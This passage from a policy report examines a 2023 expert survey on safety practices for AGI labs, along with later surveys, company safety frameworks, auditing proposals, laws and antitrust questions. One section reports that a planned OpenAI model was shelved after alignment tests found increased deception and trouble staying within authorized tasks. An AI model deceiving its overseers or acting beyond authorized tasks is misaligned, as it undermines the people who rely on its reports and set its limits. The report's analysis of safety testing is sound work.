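The overall means also conflict with the paper's appendix, which gives each sector's mean for every practice. The unweighted average of each sector's 50 means is about 1.42 for labs, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academia. This puts academics slightly ahead of lab staff, whereas the overall means put them far behind. Weighting each practice by the number of lab respondents who rated it raises the labs' figure only to 1.44.

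The text includes 13 academics and the appendix 11. The two additional academics could account for the lower academic mean in the text, but only if they disagreed with the list on balance. A difference in the number of respondents can't explain the labs' figure, because both the text and the appendix include 25 lab respondents. The authors withheld data on respondents' sectors to protect anonymity, so outsiders can't tell which figures are right.

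Lab staff had higher mean agreement than other respondents on 28 of the practices and lower mean agreement on 22. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Practice | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
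| Have an internal audit team | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinize models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Lab staff seem to have been less keen than other respondents on stopping work or giving a government advance notice, and keener on letting other researchers examine their models. If that pattern is real, averaging across all 50 practices hides it. Lab staff rated reporting accidents to state actors and other labs about as highly as everyone else did (1.71 against 1.68), so the pattern isn't a general dislike of involving governments.

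None of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant. In 50 comparisons between small groups, a few large gaps will appear by chance. But with groups this small, the survey could also have missed real differences, as the authors pointed out, so it can't establish that lab staff and outsiders agree on pausing or on notifying governments.

### A second survey

In August 2025 Reinstein called for a similar survey that would take "sample selection and question design more seriously". Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues had already improved on some parts of the design in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures for the large models that the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. They defined those models by the Act's compute threshold, so respondents didn't need to know which companies were AGI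 labs.

For each measure, respondents rated whether it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk:

- disruption of critical sectors
- harm to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with other serious threats to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

This is a harder question than whether a company "should" do something, because a measure may be good practice and still do little about a particular risk. Respondents also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together and could explain their answers in writing.

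The measures with the most support had also appeared in the GovAI survey. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, and almost two-thirds included such audits among the ten measures they chose. Agreement ranged from 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment and from 70% to 91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information. These figures are lower than the GovAI survey's 98%, but the questions differed too much to conclude that support had fallen.

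Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues had aimed for 17.2% and listed the shortfall as a limitation. The shortfall is partly an advantage for checking the GovAI survey, because it shows that audits, risk assessments and incident reporting also ranked near the top in a sample with few industry respondents. In GovAI's sample, nearly half the respondents worked at labs. But with so few people from industry, the study can't show whether lab staff want these measures.

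The second study isn't an independent replication either. Noemi Dreksler worked on both studies, and Uuk and colleagues cite the GovAI survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures. A respondent to the GovAI survey had suggested one of these, protection for whistleblowers. Both teams also chose experts partly through their own networks, and only 25% of those invited to the second study responded. The largest group of its respondents, at 38.2%, specialized in AI safety, although the rest came from fields such as critical infrastructure and discrimination.

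Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them, so that doubts about enforcement would not affect the ratings. Their survey therefore leaves open many of the same questions about implementation and enforcement as the GovAI survey. For example, an audit may be worth far less than the one respondents had in mind if the company arranges it itself and the auditor wants to be hired again.

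Respondents repeatedly raised such problems in their written comments. They noted that auditors lack standard evaluation methods and need to be independent, and that a company assessing its own model has an incentive to conclude that it can release the model. At least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible, but this covered only whether the science was good enough, not whether companies could afford the measure or would accept the delay.

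The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a much more specific questionnaire, with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and six on external safety testing before deployment. However, its questions are for companies and cover their own practices, not expert opinion on what companies should do.

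## What the paper influenced

The survey clearly influenced GovAI's own policy advice and later research, where documents cite it and show what they took from it. Its influence on official commitments and laws is much harder to establish. Many of them include the same practices for companies, but most of the survey's statements came from existing company practice and earlier proposals, which the drafters of later texts could also have used.

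### Documented uses

GovAI used the results within weeks. On 12 June 2023, it responded to a consultation on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) cited the survey in support of several recommendations and reprinted the chart of results for all 50 practices. Three of its four authors had also written the survey.

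| What GovAI recommended to the government | Survey result cited | What respondents had rated |
|---|---|---|
| Require third-party model and governance audits before and after deployment | 98% support | Labs should commission third-party model audits before deployment |
| Support a secure research API linked to the National AI Research Resource | 84% support | Labs should give independent researchers API access to deployed models |
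| Require minimum cybersecurity standards | 79%, 97% and 88% support | Labs should comply with security standards, guard against espionage and eventually match intelligence agencies' security |
| Have the authority to prevent deployment or pause training of sufficiently harmful models | The survey as a whole, without a figure | Labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities |

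The recommendations may well be right, but each goes further than the survey answers cited in its footnotes. Respondents rated what companies should do, and someone can want companies to commission audits without wanting a law that forces them to. The 98% also applies only to audits of models, while audits of a company's governance had a lower mean score, 1.3 compared with 1.8. The research API recommendation goes furthest beyond the survey. Thornton and colleagues wanted some auditors and researchers to see a model's architecture and training data and to fine-tune it, which is much deeper access than respondents had considered. They also described the survey as covering experts in government, although no respondent had reported working there.

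Uuk and colleagues list sources for each of the 27 measures in their 2024 survey, and the GovAI survey is the only source for three of them: registering large training runs, devoting a significant share of staff to safety, and disclosing how a company makes high-stakes decisions. The measure on training runs repeats GovAI's wording almost exactly, including the vague phrases "above a certain size" and "an appropriate state actor".

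The second survey changed other items more. GovAI's statement on high-stakes decisions called for public statements, while the second survey's version calls for disclosure to a regulator. The second survey also merged four items that GovAI's respondents had rated separately into one measure: board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit teams and two-person approval of critical decisions. According to a note, some sources provided only "conceptual inspiration". The GovAI paper helped determine what respondents to the second survey rated, but the questionnaire didn't show them the sources or tell them that earlier experts had agreed.

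A third document, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, borrowed much less from the GovAI survey. In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of SaferAI, scored the safety policies that AI companies had published. They took their criteria from a risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also noted that many of these criteria include practices with broad support in the survey.

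### Commitments and laws that resemble the list

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House that included outside testing before release, information sharing and stronger security. In October the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a longer guide to company practices. The source list in Uuk and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the GovAI survey overlaps with such government documents. It cites the survey alongside a 2023 White House document for five measures, and alongside a 2023 UK government document for nine. The measures for which it cites all three include third-party audits, bug bounties and information security.

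This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because work on the same practices was already under way elsewhere. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4, and the Partnership on AI held talks on safety protocols. Schuett and colleagues reported that the Alignment Research Center was also writing a standard for dangerous capabilities evaluations aimed at "leading AI companies".

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, including what they would do if they couldn't keep a model's risks within limits. That plan resembles the survey's statement on pausing development, which had a mean of 1.6. However, the companies' main promise was to publish a framework with thresholds set in advance, which none of the survey's 50 statements called for.

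California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in 2025, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which goes further than the GovAI survey results would have justified. The experts were fairly lukewarm about the statement that labs should treat internal deployments like external ones, giving it a mean score of only 1.0.

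Unless a citation or a shared author connects them to the survey, texts like these four are best treated as parallel developments.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more closely connected to the survey. Markus Anderljung, one of the survey's authors, was a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the code's governance measures. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues pointed out that the proposed AI Act's article on risk management did not explicitly mention an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain that commitment 8 of the code now requires a company to assign responsibility for assessing how well it manages systemic risks, and that the results must go to its board or an equivalent body.

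The code lets companies decide who does the assessing, so they can comply without setting up an internal audit team. Anderljung's role makes some influence plausible, but it doesn't show that the survey led to commitment 8. He had already worked on several other papers about AI governance, and the idea that a board should oversee risk is much older than any of them.

### What companies have promised

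The assessment by Stelling and colleagues shows how far companies' written commitments fall short of what experts endorsed. It covers the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised frameworks but not produced them.

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. Scores ran from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for meeting the highest standard. A statement that a company "may consider" something scored lower than a promise to do it. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

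Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from companies not making commitments that others had already made.

The table sets some of the survey's practices beside the closest criteria in the assessment.

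| Practice | Mean agreement in the survey | Scores for the closest written commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | Outside replication of evaluations: Anthropic 50%, all others 25% or less |
| Pausing if a model has dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | Four companies 50%, the other eight 25% or less |
| Board risk committee | 1.39 | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25%, the other nine 10% or less |
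| Chief risk officer | 1.38 | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; the other eight 0% |
| Internal audit team | 1.29 | Microsoft 50%, Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, the other seven 0% |

Some of this has changed since 2023, when GovAI found no public sign of the last three structures at the labs. OpenAI's board now has a safety and security committee that can review management's decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. Anthropic has an executive who approves training and deployment decisions under its policy.

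The scores need careful interpretation, though. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a demanding benchmark, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. They also counted only what the frameworks contain, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and limits.

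Rankings also depend heavily on what the assessors count. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that considers a wider range of safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. These problems matter more for comparisons between companies than for the general finding that written commitments were thin, since even the best framework scored only about a third of the available points.

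### Audits since the survey

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), develops in detail an idea that the survey stated in one sentence. The 2026 paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checks, by outsiders with access to non-public information, of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. Dreksler, Anderljung and Schuett (now Freund) co-wrote both papers.

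They propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which is about the best that outside assessors achieve today, as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at the organization. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors should be able to rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important.

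Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, auditing in their full sense of the term did not exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and tested a model once, even though companies kept changing their systems. Evaluators also depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes on their money. One exception was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper counts this review among the first audits at the lowest level. Another exception was the work of government institutes in the US and UK, which had found problems before release that developers then fixed.

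The paper also takes up two questions that participants raised at the GovAI survey's 2023 workshop. The first is how outsiders can examine models without exposing sensitive information. The paper suggests showing some material only on the company's premises, to a few auditors bound by a strict confidentiality agreement. The second is what AI can learn from auditing in other industries. The paper draws on financial auditing, where outsiders review closely guarded records, but where the collapse of Enron showed the risk of auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients.

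The survey's 98% figure measures support for auditing a model before deployment, which is only part of this program. The 2026 proposal adds continuous monitoring, staff interviews, and access to governance records and training processes, all of which cost more and expose more information. Some respondents may well support these too, but the survey didn't cover them.

In their work on internal audit, Gomez and colleagues build on Schuett's paper on the subject and do not cite the survey. They start with the choice an internal audit team faces between examining the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and the company's governance. Tests of models give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Findings about governance last longer but reveal less about what a model can do.

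The same tension affects how often to audit. Companies in other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. But the computing power used to train AI models has been doubling about every six months, so an annual finding can be out of date long before the next audit. More frequent audits take time from people working on safety. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual reviews for governance and stable systems, extra reviews where risks change quickly, and automated checks where possible. They also see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists, since this can keep sensitive material inside the company while adding some independence.

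### A release that testing stopped

Companies have made firmer promises about the survey's highest-rated practice, assessing risks before deployment. In the framework assessment, 10 of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of test results. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

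This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of its own tests. It also shows a gap in the survey's statement on risk assessment, which doesn't specify which results should prevent a release. The separate statement on pausing concerns dangerous capabilities, but the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior. OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided that the model had failed it. An outside auditor might have reached the same conclusion, but would have needed some authority over the release to enforce it.

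### Racing, liability and antitrust

Participants in a workshop that the survey team held on 5 May 2023 anticipated many of these difficulties. They distinguished obstacles to identifying best practices from obstacles to getting labs to adopt them. The first kind included a lack of evaluation criteria, disagreement about when AGI might arrive, and the absence of agreed definitions, including one of "AGI" itself. The second kind included racing, antitrust and liability.

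Companies' policies have since come to address racing. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks allowed them to consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 version said the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little once a rival has created the danger. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standards of all the others.

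Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could also benefit legally, since an independent audit could help a developer, or a business using its models, show in court that it had taken reasonable care.

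Antitrust worries apply to practices that need competitors to cooperate, but they haven't prevented all such cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems. This is close to the inter-lab scrutiny that survey respondents had rated third from last, although the survey's statement concerned models not yet deployed.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to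 wait for one.

The suit concerns a slowdown, so even a ruling against the companies might not settle whether they can share test results or warnings about security threats. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.
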